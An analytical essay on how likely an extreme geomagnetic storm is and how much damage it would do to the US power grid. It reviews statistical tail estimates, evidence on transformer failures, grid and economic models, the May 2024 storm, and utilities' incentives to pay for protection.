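To get from storms of 300 or 400 nT to one of 850, researchers fit a curve to the sizes of the storms they have and extend it. The far end of the curve, where the largest storms lie, is its tail. They have mostly used three shapes, each of which gives the chance that a storm larger than some minimum u will also exceed a size x:

- **Exponential:** e^(−(x − u)/β). Each fixed step up in size, say 100 nT, cuts the number of storms by the same proportion. The constant β sets how large that cut is.
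- **Power law:** (x/u)^(−a). Each doubling in size cuts the number by the same proportion, so the tail thins out much more slowly.
- **Lognormal:** the logarithm of storm size follows a bell curve. This is what one would expect if many independent factors multiply together to make a storm. Its tail is thinner than a power law's and eventually thicker than an exponential's.

The extreme storms are the ones that matter, and estimates of how often they occur depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, even when the estimates for ordinary storms are similar. Suppose that half of all storms above 100 nT also exceed 200 nT. If the tail is exponential, the share halves with every further 100 nT, so one in 128 storms above 100 nT exceeds 800 nT and about one in 33,000 exceeds 1,600 nT. If the tail is a power law, the share halves with every doubling of intensity, so one in 8 exceeds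 800 nT and one in 16 exceeds 1,600 nT.

David Roodman showed the effect on real data in a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy. Between 1957 and 2014 he counted 373 storms above 100 nT, or about 65 per decade. He first fitted a power law, under which 0.30% of storms would reach 850 nT:

1 − (1 − 0.0030)^64.6 = 17.6% per decade

He then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. One of its main results is that the tail of almost any distribution comes to resemble a member of a single family, the generalised Pareto:

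[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law, zero gives an exponential, and a negative ξ means there is a largest possible storm. The data determine ξ, so the researcher doesn't have to choose in advance. Roodman's fit implied that only 0.005% of storms would reach 850 nT, or a 0.33% chance per decade, so the two estimates from the same 373 storms differed by a factor of more than fifty.

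The second curve fits better. On Roodman's graph, the storms follow a power law up to about 300 nT and then fall below it. But only a handful of storms exceeded 300 nT, and Roodman thought his own result looked a bit low. A Carrington-size storm has happened in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, though a risk of 0.33% per decade implies only about a 7% chance of one in that time.

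### The main estimates

In 2012 Pete Riley, a physicist in San Diego, fitted a power law and calculated a 12% chance of another Carrington-size storm within ten years. *Wired* publicized the figure in a headline about a 1-in-8 chance of catastrophe by 2020. Roodman objected that Riley had assumed the power law without testing it and had given no margin of error. Both complaints are fair. Riley's later talk, *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events* (2014), lists the power law among its assumptions, along with the assumptions that storms occur independently and at a roughly steady rate.

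A lognormal curve has a thinner tail than a power law, but it does not always give a much lower estimate. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2015), in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*, found that a lognormal curve fitted the storms of 1957 to 2012 better than a power law. They still estimated 1.13 Carrington-size storms per century, or about an 11% chance per decade, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 21%. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, got 10.3% per decade from a power law and only 3.0% from a lognormal. They warned that the result also depends on the definition of an extreme event, the data and the fitting method. The gap between the two lognormal estimates, 11% and 3%, supports this.

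Roodman then found a fault in his own method. Most statistical techniques assume a large sample, but he had only a few big storms to work with. He generated millions of artificial data sets with known answers and checked how often each technique's 95% range contained the true one. For most techniques, it did so only 85% to 90% of the time. For an older technique, the likelihood ratio test, the rate was close to 95%. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, he used that test to widen his range from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6% per decade, and a separate correction raised his central estimate to 0.70%. The top of the new range almost reaches Riley's 12%, which he had criticised. Riley's figure is still a poor central estimate, but the modern data cannot rule it out.

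Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, questioned a different assumption, that storms arrive independently at a steady rate. They found that large storms cluster, so that a long quiet spell makes another storm less likely in the near future. Their formula for the chance of waiting longer than t days for the next storm is:

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^γ)

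For a storm of 850 nT, they estimated τ at 563,882 days and γ at 0.68. A γ of 1 would mean a steady rate, and anything lower means clustering. Taking 58,000 days as the time since 1859, they put the chance of such a storm in the following decade at 0.92%, with a 95% range of 0.46% to 1.88%. This range is the narrowest of the estimates, and probably too narrow. The same formula gives about 3% for the ten years immediately after a Carrington-size storm, so the lower figure depends heavily on the assumption that clustering observed over a few decades also holds over a century and a half. The calculation also assumes that no such storm has occurred since 1859, but reconstructions of the 1872 and 1921 storms contradict this.

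A longer record raises the estimate again. In *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles* (2020), Chapman, Horne and Watkins used an index that begins in 1868 and draws on two observatories on opposite sides of the Earth. The aa index records extremes only coarsely, so they averaged the top 0.5% of readings in each year and converted these averages to Dst using the period since 1957, when both indices exist. That gave them 150 yearly maximums instead of about 60. In the tail of the distribution, the odds fell exponentially, roughly halving with each extra 100 nT. They concluded that a 1-in-151-year storm would measure 809 ± 146 nT, which makes a Carrington-size storm roughly a 1-in-150-year event.

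| Estimate | Data | Method | Chance per decade of a Carrington-size storm | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | Dst | Power law | 12% | None given |
| Love and colleagues, 2015 | Dst, 1957–2012 | Lognormal | 11% | 4–21% |
| Open Philanthropy (Roodman, 2015) | Dst, 1957–2014 | Generalised Pareto | 0.33% | 0–4.0% |
| Open Philanthropy (Roodman's update) | Same | Same, corrected for small samples | 0.70% | 0–11.6% |
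| Riley and Love, 2017 | Dst | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Dst | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | Dst, 1957–2017 | Clustered waiting times | 0.92% | 0.46–1.88% |
| Chapman and colleagues, 2020 | aa index, 1868–2017 | Exponential | About 6.5% | Given as storm size: 663–955 nT |
| Love and colleagues, 2024 | Dst, 1902–2019 | Extreme value theory | 1.0% or 2.2% | 0.4–2.4% or 0.9–4.9% |

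The ranges that researchers reported as probabilities are 95% intervals, except those in the last row, which are 68% intervals. The last row's ranges reflect only uncertainty about the size of the 1859 storm, so the full uncertainty is greater.

Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey has helped estimate the size of a 100-year storm three times. The 2015 lognormal fit gave 880 nT. *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) allowed for an upper limit on storm size and gave 542 nT. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) extended the record back to 1902 and gave 663 nT. In the 2021 study, Love found that all three models he tried described the data well and concluded that standard tests could not identify the best one.

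It is also unclear from the data whether storms have a maximum size. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) derives a ceiling of about 851 nT from the storms of 1957 to 2014, which would make the Carrington event close to the worst case. That ceiling is somewhat suspect because it falls almost exactly on the largest storm people worry about. Love's 2019 study found the Dst record insufficient to locate a ceiling with any useful accuracy, and his 2021 model had a physically based ceiling of 2,500 nT.

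### Storms outside the modern record

The simplest check is to count the extreme storms since 1859, leaving out that year's storm because it prompted the question. If the 1872 and 1921 storms both qualify, there have been two in 167 years, which implies a chance of about 11% per decade. With only two events, the 95% range is very wide, from about 1% to 35%. Still, if there were a constant chance of 0.92% per decade, as Moriña and colleagues estimate, the probability of two or more storms in that time would be only about 1%. The reconstructed sizes of the 1872 and 1921 storms may be wrong, but they are a reason to doubt the lowest estimates.

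Near misses are another reason. On 23 July 2012 a very fast coronal mass ejection left the far side of the sun. NASA's STEREO-A spacecraft, about four months ahead of Earth on a similar orbit, lay in its path and measured it. The cloud travelled as far as Earth's orbit in just under 18 hours, almost exactly the time the Carrington cloud took. It was that fast partly because an earlier eruption had cleared the way. If it had left a couple of weeks sooner or later, it would have hit Earth.

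How bad a hit would have been is less clear than news coverage suggested. Roodman cites an estimate of 480 to 1,182 nT, depending on how the cloud's magnetic field lined up with the Earth's. That range runs from below the March 1989 storm to twice its size. When the same scientists simulated the impact, they found the electric fields in the ground might have been "comparable or slightly larger" than those of 1989 or 2003.

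An even faster cloud did reach Earth in August 1972, in 14.6 hours, but its magnetic field pointed north, so the storm was mild. *Extreme solar events* (2022) cites an estimate that it would have caused a storm of about 1,400 nT if the field had pointed south. The sun therefore produced at least two clouds in forty years that might have caused storms as large as the Carrington event or larger, but neither appears in the Dst record as an extreme storm. Chapman and colleagues treat storms above about 1,000 nT as a separate class because they seem to need special conditions, such as the interacting eruptions of July 2012. If that is right, we can't learn much about how often the largest storms occur by counting ordinary ones.

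Tree rings and polar ice preserve a much longer record, but mostly of solar particle events rather than geomagnetic storms. High-energy particles from the sun create radioactive carbon and chlorine in the atmosphere, which end up in the rings and ice. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (2026) estimates that the most extreme particle events happen roughly once every 1,500 years. Pujol (2026), in *Une tempête solaire 10 fois plus puissante*, reports that researchers have found four possible events of intermediate size in almost 2,000 years of European tree rings. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) finds no rise in radioactive chlorine from the 1859 storm, so a geomagnetic storm can be among the largest on record without leaving a trace in the ice.

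### Were past storms ten times stronger?

Kappenman bases his case on the speed of magnetic change, which he reasonably argues matters more to a grid than Dst. He puts it at 479 nT per minute over Quebec in March 1989. For the storm of May 1921, he calculated about 4,800 nT per minute, ten times the Quebec figure, from a reported electric field of 20 V/km in Sweden. His scenario for a 100-year storm applies changes of that order to a band across the United States.

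Roodman traced the 20 V/km figure back through a conference paper, a 1961 article and an encyclopaedia to David Stenquist, a Swedish telegraph engineer who wrote about the storm in 1925. Protective parts had melted on copper lines with a resistance of 2.5 ohms per kilometre, which took a current of more than 2.5 A, so Stenquist inferred that the field had reached at least 6.3 V/km. The parts on iron lines, with a resistance of 8 ohms per kilometre, had not melted, so he inferred that the field had stayed below 20 V/km. He settled on about 10 V/km. Later writers reported his upper limit as a measurement, and the campaigners' 2026 complaint to FERC repeated the error.

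Correcting the mistake halves Kappenman's ratio. Roodman also objects that the ratio compares a peak at one place, the 1921 Swedish figure, with a figure for a whole region, 479 nT per minute. Comparing peaks at single places removes most of the remaining difference. The highest single reading in March 1989 was 1,994 nT per minute, at Brorfelde in Denmark, and an observatory in Sweden recorded 2,688 in July 1982. The corrected 1921 figure, about 2,500, is no higher than the 1982 reading. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, also reviewed Kappenman's analysis and thought storms ten times larger than those on record unlikely.

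Roodman concluded that no storm of the past two centuries was more than about twice as strong as the largest recent ones. Later work is mostly consistent with this but allows for somewhat stronger storms. *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) cites simulations in which an extreme storm produces electric fields more than twice as strong as those of March 1989.

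Fields of 20 V/km may still be possible, despite the case against a factor of ten. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024; published in *AGU Advances* in September 2026) fitted lognormal curves to the fields that past storms would have produced across the United States. At the worst site, the peak was about 25 V/km for a 100-year storm, 28 for a 150-year storm and 32 for a 250-year storm. These peaks are far above the 8 V/km in NERC's reference storm, although the two figures describe areas of different size. By the same method, the May 2024 storm had isolated peaks near 12 V/km, and the grid came through it. A very high field at one site is therefore weak evidence for Kappenman's scenario of a continental disaster, which requires extreme conditions over thousands of miles at once.

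### Does the Earth limit the largest storms?

As the solar wind gets stronger, the currents it drives over the poles increase and then seem to level off. Some physicists have found this apparent limit on the Earth's response reassuring, but Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms*, which *Nature* published in July 2026, that the levelling off comes from measurement error.

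Spacecraft usually measure the solar wind about 1.5 million km from Earth, and it changes before it gets here. An extreme reading is more likely to overestimate what arrives than to underestimate it, because moderate conditions are much more common. Researchers then match the extreme reading to the Earth's response to weaker wind, and conclude that the response has stopped increasing. When Sivadas and colleagues corrected for this, the response rose in a straight line throughout the range of the data. If that trend continues in still stronger solar wind, the impact would be twice as large as scientists had thought.

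This doesn't double the estimates in the table, because they come from magnetometers on the ground, which measure the Earth's response directly, without relying on solar wind data. The study weakens one physical argument for expecting an upper limit on that response, though Sivadas and colleagues say a limit may still exist beyond the range of the measurements.

### Could more data settle the dispute?

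Waiting for more storms would take far too long to settle how likely an extreme one is. Suppose one person puts the chance of a Carrington-size storm at 1% per decade and another puts it at 10%. The chance of a century without one is 90% if the first person is right and 35% if the second is. A hundred quiet years would therefore favour the first estimate by only about 2.6 to 1, which would persuade few people who had good reasons for the higher figure.

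Old records can help sooner. Love extended the Dst series back to 1902 and estimated that a storm like that of March 1989 occurs about once every 45 years on average. According to Space Weather Archive's *The Chance of Storms Just Doubled* (2021), people had once thought of it as a 100-year storm. More observatory yearbooks could improve estimates of the sizes of the 1872 and 1921 storms, and spacecraft can count fast eruptions that miss the Earth. This work might reduce the spread of estimates from a factor of thirty or more to perhaps five. It probably won't reveal the shape of the distribution's tail, which depends on storms nobody has measured.

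Estimates for storms of about the 1989 size agree fairly well. Love's return period implies about 20% per decade. Chapman and colleagues rank 1989 as the fifth most active year in 150, which implies about 29%. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts* cites a weighted average of 37% from several studies. Grid operators can justify preparing for a repeat of March 1989, or adopting cheap measures such as better relay settings, without settling how likely the most extreme storms are.

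The evidence supports a probability of 1% to 10% per decade for a Carrington-size storm. A few per cent seems the most reasonable figure, because the lowest estimates are hard to reconcile with the storms before 1957 and the highest rely on distribution tails that fit the modern data less well. Popik's 1% a year, or about 10% per decade, is at the top of this range, which makes it high but not absurd for a Carrington-size storm. But he applies it to the storm in Kappenman's scenario, which is ten times as strong as the 1989 storm, and none of these studies supports that frequency for a storm of that size. Estimates for such large storms depend mostly on the choice of tail. For a storm of 1,760 nT, only three times the Dst of 1989, Riley's power law gave 1.5% per decade and Moriña and colleagues' model gives 0.0005%.

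A tenfold range in the estimated probability of an extreme storm is wide enough to change a decision about expensive hardware. Blocking devices that would be well worth buying if the probability were 10% per decade could be a waste of money at 1%, unless a single storm would do enough damage to justify them even then.

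## How much damage would an extreme storm do?

Estimates of what an extreme storm would cost the United States range from about $1 billion a day to more than $2 trillion in total. They differ mainly because researchers disagree about how many transformers would fail and how long outages would last. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2018) that it was "not clear how severe a risk" storms pose to the grid.

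### The high and low estimates

The most alarming figures are based on one consultant's simulations. In *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, Kappenman (2010) assumed a storm that changes the magnetic field by 4,800 nT per minute at a geomagnetic latitude of 50 degrees. He calculated the resulting current in the 345, 500 and 765 kV network and marked the regions where the system might collapse. He considered transformers to be at risk if they would carry at least 30 A or 90 A per phase. Popik interpreted the result to mean that 130 million people would lose power for several years.

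That 4,800 figure depends on the misreported Swedish measurement from 1921. Kappenman also ran a milder storm of 2,400 nT per minute, which he expected about once in 30 years. Observatories have recorded changes of roughly that size, at least at single sites. In that storm, he found that about 216 transformers might receive more current over time than the one that failed at the Salem nuclear plant in 1989. Whether they would fail too depends on how typical Salem was.

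The other work people often cite for very high loss estimates is a 2008 workshop report from the US National Academies. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) lists it among the sources that predict trillions of dollars in damage and years of recovery.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London reached a similar total in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013). Its scientific advisers modelled how a Carrington-size storm would heat transformers, but did not model voltage collapse. Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans would be at risk of losing power for 16 days to two years, depending on the supply of spare transformers, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. It thought the location of the failures mattered more than their number. A weaker storm that damaged only 10 or 20 transformers could cause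 a long blackout if they served the same densely populated stretch of the Atlantic coast.

Other economists assumed a blackout instead of modeling damage to transformers. In *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*, Oughton, Skelton and colleagues (2017) modeled four blackouts covering 8% to 66% of the US population and calculated losses of $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. On average, only 49% of the cost arose inside the blackout zone, and the rest spread to other places through supply chains.

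Assumptions about lost supply and repair time can determine the damage estimate. Verma and colleagues describe a global study of a storm like that of March 1989. The study assumed that the worst-hit areas would lose 10% of their electricity supply and that replacing transformers would take a year, and it estimated worldwide losses of $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion. The actual 1989 storm did about C$13.2 million of damage to the power grid, according to *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*. Lloyd's puts the economic cost of the Quebec blackout at C$13.2 billion, but the matching digits suggest that somebody confused millions with billions.

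At the low end, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked for western grid lines longer than 150 miles that had no series capacitors to block induced current, then simulated losing the transformers at either end. It found so few such lines that it judged the western grid not substantially at risk. NERC's expectation of a blackout lasting hours to days is also at the low end. Researchers in Japan estimated that a 24-hour blackout across the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, would cost only $130 million to $160 million, and warned that even this might be too high.

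Oughton (2021), in *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather*, reviewed the economic literature from 1989 to 2017 and criticized many analysts for ignoring the physical effects on equipment and the layout of the network. That criticism applies to any estimate, high or low, that starts from an assumed blackout.

### Do storms destroy transformers?

Engineers have evidence from real failures, experiments and thermal models. In *Coming Down to Earth*, Roodman (2015) found the experiments and models reassuring, but not the failures.

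The clearest failure was at Salem, New Jersey, where coils inside a transformer charred and broke. The shutdown came ten days after the storm. But Salem was unusually exposed because the plant stands on an artificial island in Delaware Bay, above resistive rock, and its transformers electrically connected the regional grid to the highly conductive ocean.

The evidence from South Africa is harder to dismiss, because engineers had thought the country too far from the poles to be in danger. After the storms of October 2003, eight large transformers there (twelve, according to Lloyd's) deteriorated and failed over weeks or months. Overheated insulation releases gases into the oil that cools a transformer, and in one unit at the Matimba power station, gas levels began rising slowly right after the storms. Roodman suggests that moderate currents may be the most dangerous, since they can damage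 insulation without being strong enough to trip the equipment that would disconnect the transformer.

Kappenman has also published graphs in which US transformer failures rise after the stormy years of 1982 and 1989. Roodman could not obtain the underlying data, but the graphs made him "reasonably confident" that solar activity is a major cause of failures. The solar physicist Karel Schrijver, who has studied insurance claims for electrical equipment, suggested that a long period of moderate activity might cost as much as one large storm. If so, some of the damage is already happening, and utilities are attributing it to other causes.

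Experiments suggest that the damage would be smaller. In the early 1990s, engineers from Tokyo Electric Power and three manufacturers fed direct current into scaled-down transformers. The largest model, of the type they thought most vulnerable, warmed by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes at 200 A and then stabilised. They concluded that such currents were too rare and too brief to shorten a transformer's life much. Finnish engineers tested a new full-size unit, and a team in Quebec tested two production transformers, with similar results. None of these tests fully matched the conditions of a real storm. The current was steady, and engineers can rarely test a transformer under a normal load because they would have to find a use for enough electricity to supply a small city. Many transformers in service are also decades old.

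Duration matters because a transformer takes time to heat up. Rivers and colleagues use this formula for its hottest metal parts:

T = T* × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) + 90

T* is the rise in temperature that a given current would eventually cause, t is how long the current lasts, τ describes how quickly the part warms, and 90°C is the temperature of the surrounding oil. Suppose T* is 110°C, as in the Japanese test, and τ is 8 minutes:

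- after 2 minutes: 114°C
- after 10 minutes: 168°C
- after 30 minutes: 197°C

Rivers and colleagues use a safe limit of 180°C for transformers up to 25 years old, 160°C for those aged 25 to 40, and 140°C for older ones. In this example, a surge lasting two minutes is harmless, one lasting ten minutes endangers transformers over 25 years old, and one lasting half an hour endangers every transformer. Even accurate test results from a new transformer can therefore be a poor guide to the risk to a utility's oldest units.

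Ramsis Girgis and Kiran Vedante, engineers at ABB, modelled this heating and concluded that the "great majority" of transformers would survive. They argue that distorted current would trip protective equipment almost at once, before the metal overheated. They attribute the Salem failures to an old design, and the South African ones to excess insulation that kept oil from circulating. These explanations may be right, but transformers with old or poor designs are still in service. The two engineers published almost no detail of their method, and ABB and the companies it absorbed made most of the large transformers in the United States. Roodman thought a risk this large called for "a more disinterested assessment".

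This evidence makes Kappenman's scenario, in which hundreds of transformers burn out within minutes, unlikely. It is more consistent with scattered failures among old or badly placed transformers, many of them weeks after the storm. A slow series of failures could still be serious if it used up the country's spare transformers.

### From magnetic field to economic loss

The national model that Oughton and colleagues published in September 2026 is the first to link every stage for the whole United States, from the magnetic field to the economy. Earlier researchers had usually covered either the physics and engineering or the economics. The calculation has six steps:

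1. The researchers took magnetic records of 92 storms since 1985 and estimated the field between observatories.
2. They converted this to an electric field, using surveys of how well the ground conducts at about 1,700 sites. They then fitted a lognormal curve to the storm peaks at each site to estimate the field in storms with return periods of 100 to 250 years.
3. They added up the field along each of roughly 16,000 transmission lines to get a voltage.
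4. They solved the grid as a direct-current circuit to find the current in each transformer. Utilities keep transformer details confidential, so the researchers repeated this 2,000 times with different plausible equipment.
5. They converted each current into a probability of failure.
6. They assigned every home and business to its nearest substation, counted those whose substation had failed, and calculated the lost spending and its effect on suppliers.

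The fifth step matters most. The probability that a transformer carrying I amperes per phase will fail is:

P = Φ[(ln I − ln 75) / β]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the risk rises. The researchers drew β at random between 0.25 and 0.5, and used a figure below 75 A for older transformers. If β is 0.4, a new transformer has a 16% chance of failing at 50 A, 50% at 75 A and 96% at 150 A.

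The economic step uses an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. If people in a blacked-out city stop buying cars, carmakers elsewhere order less steel, and steelmakers order less coal. The total fall in output is:

Δx = (I − A)^(−1) × Δf

Here Δf is the initial fall in spending, and A lists the purchases each industry needs to make a dollar of output. I is now the identity matrix, not a current.

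*The Economic Costs of Solar Storms* (Sidder, 2026) summarises the published results. A 100-year storm would cut off power to 3.5 million people and cost $1.22 billion a day. A 250-year storm would cut off power to more than 135,000 businesses and cost $1.81 billion a day, including about $980 million in direct losses. Verma and colleagues estimate that the 250-year storm would cut off about 5.1 million people, and they give a 95% range of $1.65 billion to $1.96 billion for the daily cost.

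That range is misleadingly narrow, because it covers only uncertainty in the inputs that the researchers varied. A draft from June 2026 gave $2.04 billion and 5.7 million people for the same storm, which is outside the published range. The choice of economic method matters less for the national total, but it can greatly change the forecast for a single industry. In the draft, switching from a method that traces lost spending back to suppliers to one that traces lost production forward to customers changed the total by only 6%, but raised losses in trade and transport from $39 million to $282 million a day.

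### Virginia and the global estimate

In November 2026 Verma and colleagues applied the same method to Virginia. They kept the national electric fields but built a new network model from public maps. Its 2,624 substations cover Virginia and the surrounding states, because current crosses state borders. They estimated that a 100-year storm would cause losses in Virginia of $145.5 million a day and put 339,000 people at risk, rising to $230.6 million a day and 535,000 people for a 250-year storm. The danger was greatest around Richmond, where the fields are strong and high-voltage lines are concentrated. At one substation south of the city, the average simulated current in a 100-year storm was 186 A per phase.

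Rivers and colleagues, who study threats to the world's food supply, estimated how many people would lose power for months or years. They calculated electric fields from 37 years of magnetic records at Fresno, California, and scaled them to Europe and the rest of North America by latitude and ground type. They then used crowd-sourced maps of power lines to work out the currents, and applied the heating formula above. They assumed that utilities could replace a third of their transformers from spares, so an area faced a long blackout only if more than a third overheated. They estimated that a once-in-10,000-year storm would cause long blackouts for about 1% of people, or 7.4 million in Europe and 4.1 million in North America.

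Reviewers objected that the map of the electric field was too smooth, so results for a particular region could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that 37 years of data was too little to tell much about a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Rivers and colleagues lacked the resources to revise the paper and released it with the objections listed at the front. They still think a global catastrophe is unlikely.

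The two models differ more than their totals suggest. In Rivers and colleagues' model, it takes a 10,000-year storm to cut off power to 4.1 million people in North America, while in Oughton and colleagues' model, a 100-year storm cuts off almost as many in the United States alone. Part of the reason is that Rivers and colleagues count only areas where overheating exhausts the spare transformers, while Oughton and colleagues also count substations where a protective relay trips by mistake. Operators might restore those substations the same day.

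| Estimate | Storm | People without power | Length of outage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappenman, 2010 | 4,800 nT per minute | 130 million, in Popik's reading | Several years, in Popik's reading | – |
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Carrington-size | 20–40 million | 16 days to 2 years | $0.6–2.6 trillion in total |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2017 | Assumed blackouts | 8–66% of the US population | Not estimated | $6.2–41.5 billion a day |
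| Rivers and colleagues, 2024 | 10,000-year | 4.1 million in North America, 7.4 million in Europe | Months to years | – |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2026 | 250-year | 5.1 million | Not estimated | $1.81 billion a day |
| Verma and colleagues, 2026 | 250-year, Virginia only | 535,000 | Not estimated | $231 million a day |

### What the models leave out

The national, Virginia and global models all leave out voltage collapse and cascades, in which the loss of one line or substation overloads the next. In March 1989, voltage collapse cut off power to six million people in Quebec, more than the national model predicts for the entire United States in a 250-year storm. A model of overheating transformers would have predicted almost none of that blackout.

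Leaving out collapse and cascades makes the estimate of how many people initially lose power too low, probably by a wide margin. The effect on the estimate of long-term damage is less clear. If ABB's engineers are right that a quick blackout spares transformers, a model without collapse would predict too many transformer failures, because it would leave transformers running under stress when they would actually be switched off. But the voltage surge when Quebec's grid broke apart damaged two transformers, and repeated collapses could cause more such damage.

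Oughton and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. That is reasonable for the effects they excluded, but several of their other choices push the result up:

- They expose every site to its own worst field at the same moment, which no real storm would do.
- They take 75 A as the current at which half of transformers fail. NERC chose that figure as the level at which an owner must study a transformer's heating, and Verma and colleagues point out that it is not a measured threshold for failure.
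- They do not allow for operators rerouting power, or for backup generators at hospitals and data centres.

A 250-year storm would probably cost more than $1.81 billion on the first day, because of voltage collapse. A month later, the daily cost could well be below that figure, because operators would have restored every substation that tripped without being damaged.

### The storm of May 2024

The storm of 10–12 May 2024 let researchers compare these models with measurements. Its Dst reached −406 nT, the strongest since 1989. *GIC--Related Observations* gathers data on induced current from across the United States. The researchers started with 413 sets of readings but discarded most because of errors, gaps, duplication or readings too far apart in time, which left 47 sites nationwide.

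The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had calculated the current at four of these sites from detailed knowledge of its own network. Its results had correlations above 0.8 with the measurements. The researchers then tried a reference model built like the national one, from public maps and standard values for equipment. Across 43 sites its correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.85, and at most sites its errors were larger than if it had predicted the average current throughout. The physics works well when the modeller knows the grid, but outsiders don't know it well enough to predict the current in a particular transformer. Even monitors less than 10 km apart sometimes recorded almost unrelated currents.

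NERC's method of scaling a storm by latitude and ground type fit the measurements better. The product of those two factors had a correlation of 0.76 with the largest current at each site. But the relationship was only about half as steep in a weaker storm that October, so planners cannot use the May figures to predict the currents in a much stronger storm.

Verma and colleagues also ran the May 2024 storm through their Virginia model, which estimated that 323,000 people would be at risk of losing power, at a cost of $137.8 million a day. That is almost as bad as their 100-year storm. Yet *GIC--Related Observations* lists problems with satellites, GPS and farming, but no blackout in the United States. An estimate of people at risk is not quite a forecast, and operators may have helped by taking precautions, as they did in New Zealand. Still, a model that finds hundreds of thousands of people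 at risk in a storm that the grid survived is probably too pessimistic about transformers, most likely because of its 75 A threshold.

The May 2024 storm doesn't show that the grid would survive a repeat of the 1859 Carrington event. Measured by Dst, it was less than half as strong as the usual estimate for Carrington, and the grid's response may not grow in proportion to a storm's strength. Voltage can collapse within seconds once reactive power runs short, so a grid that copes easily with one storm may fail completely in another twice as strong. Heating has thresholds too. A larger storm would also push the electrojets farther south, over transformers that have never carried much induced current. Any slow damage from May 2024 might not be public. Roodman suspects that utilities and manufacturers know more about such failures than they disclose.

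### Days or months without power

Damage estimates range from billions to trillions of dollars mostly because the outages they cover differ in length. The daily loss for each person without power is roughly similar across studies. The 2026 national model implies about $355, and the 2017 blackout scenarios imply roughly $200 to $240. At $355 a day, Lloyd's lower total of $0.6 trillion corresponds to 20 million people without power for 12 weeks, and its upper total of $2.6 trillion corresponds to 40 million people without power for six months.

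A daily loss figure leaves out how long the outage lasts. If every substation that failed in the 250-year storm only tripped and came back within a day, the loss would be $1.81 billion. If every one needed a new transformer and waited 5 to 16 months for it, with no spares and no way to reroute power, the loss would be about $275 billion to $880 billion. Oughton and colleagues did not model recovery, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

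A wide blackout lasting a few days is the best-supported outcome of an extreme storm. At the rates in the 2017 study, a three-day blackout would cost about $19 billion if it covered 8% of Americans and $125 billion if it covered two-thirds of them. Some transformers would probably fail, mostly old or exposed ones, and a few areas might wait months for full power. Losses in the trillions would require many transformer failures in the same populated region and a shortage of spares. Tests and past storms don't suggest that this is likely, but it remains possible because no one has tested old, fully loaded transformers in realistic storm conditions.

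## Who pays for protection, and is it worth the cost?

A utility that installs a blocking device pays for all of it, but most of the benefit goes to other people. If the device prevents a blackout, the utility keeps selling electricity and saves on repairs, while its customers keep their heating, wages and production. A utility may therefore turn down protection that would be worth buying for society. Whether utilities have done so depends on what the protection costs and how much damage it would avert.

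### The utility's share of the loss

Let C be the yearly cost of protection, p the chance of a storm in any year, L the loss that protection would avert, and s the share of that loss that the utility itself would bear. The utility gains from protection if:

s × p × L > C

Society's test is the same without the share:

p × L > C

Suppose a storm with a 1% chance each year would cause $1 billion of avoidable losses in one utility's territory. Preventing those losses is worth up to $10 million a year to society, but a utility that would bear only 5% of them has reason to pay at most $500,000 a year. If protection costs $2 million a year, the utility will decline it. This is underinvestment, because another dollar spent on protection would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss. If protection costs $12 million a year, the utility is right to decline, because protection would cost more than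 the expected loss to society as a whole.

A utility's lost sales are a small part of the total cost of a blackout. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025), a study of New Zealand's grid, cites a cost to American customers of $5,000 to $15,000 for each megawatt-hour they go without. At a retail price of around $150 per megawatt-hour, the utility loses revenue equal to 1% to 3% of that cost, and it saves some fuel. Repairs may not add much. Equipment damage in the 1989 Quebec blackout came to about $6.5 million, while an American assessment in 1990 estimated that a similar blackout in the northeastern United States would cost $3 billion to $6 billion.

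Lawsuits could raise the share, but American law limits them. A utility's terms of service commonly excuse it from paying for an outage unless it was grossly negligent, and even then some people harmed by the outage may be unable to sue. A jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent in New York City's 1977 blackout, but the state's highest court later ruled that a tenant who fell on an unlit stairway could not sue the company, because his landlord had bought the electricity for the stairs. Popik may still be right that utilities fear such claims.

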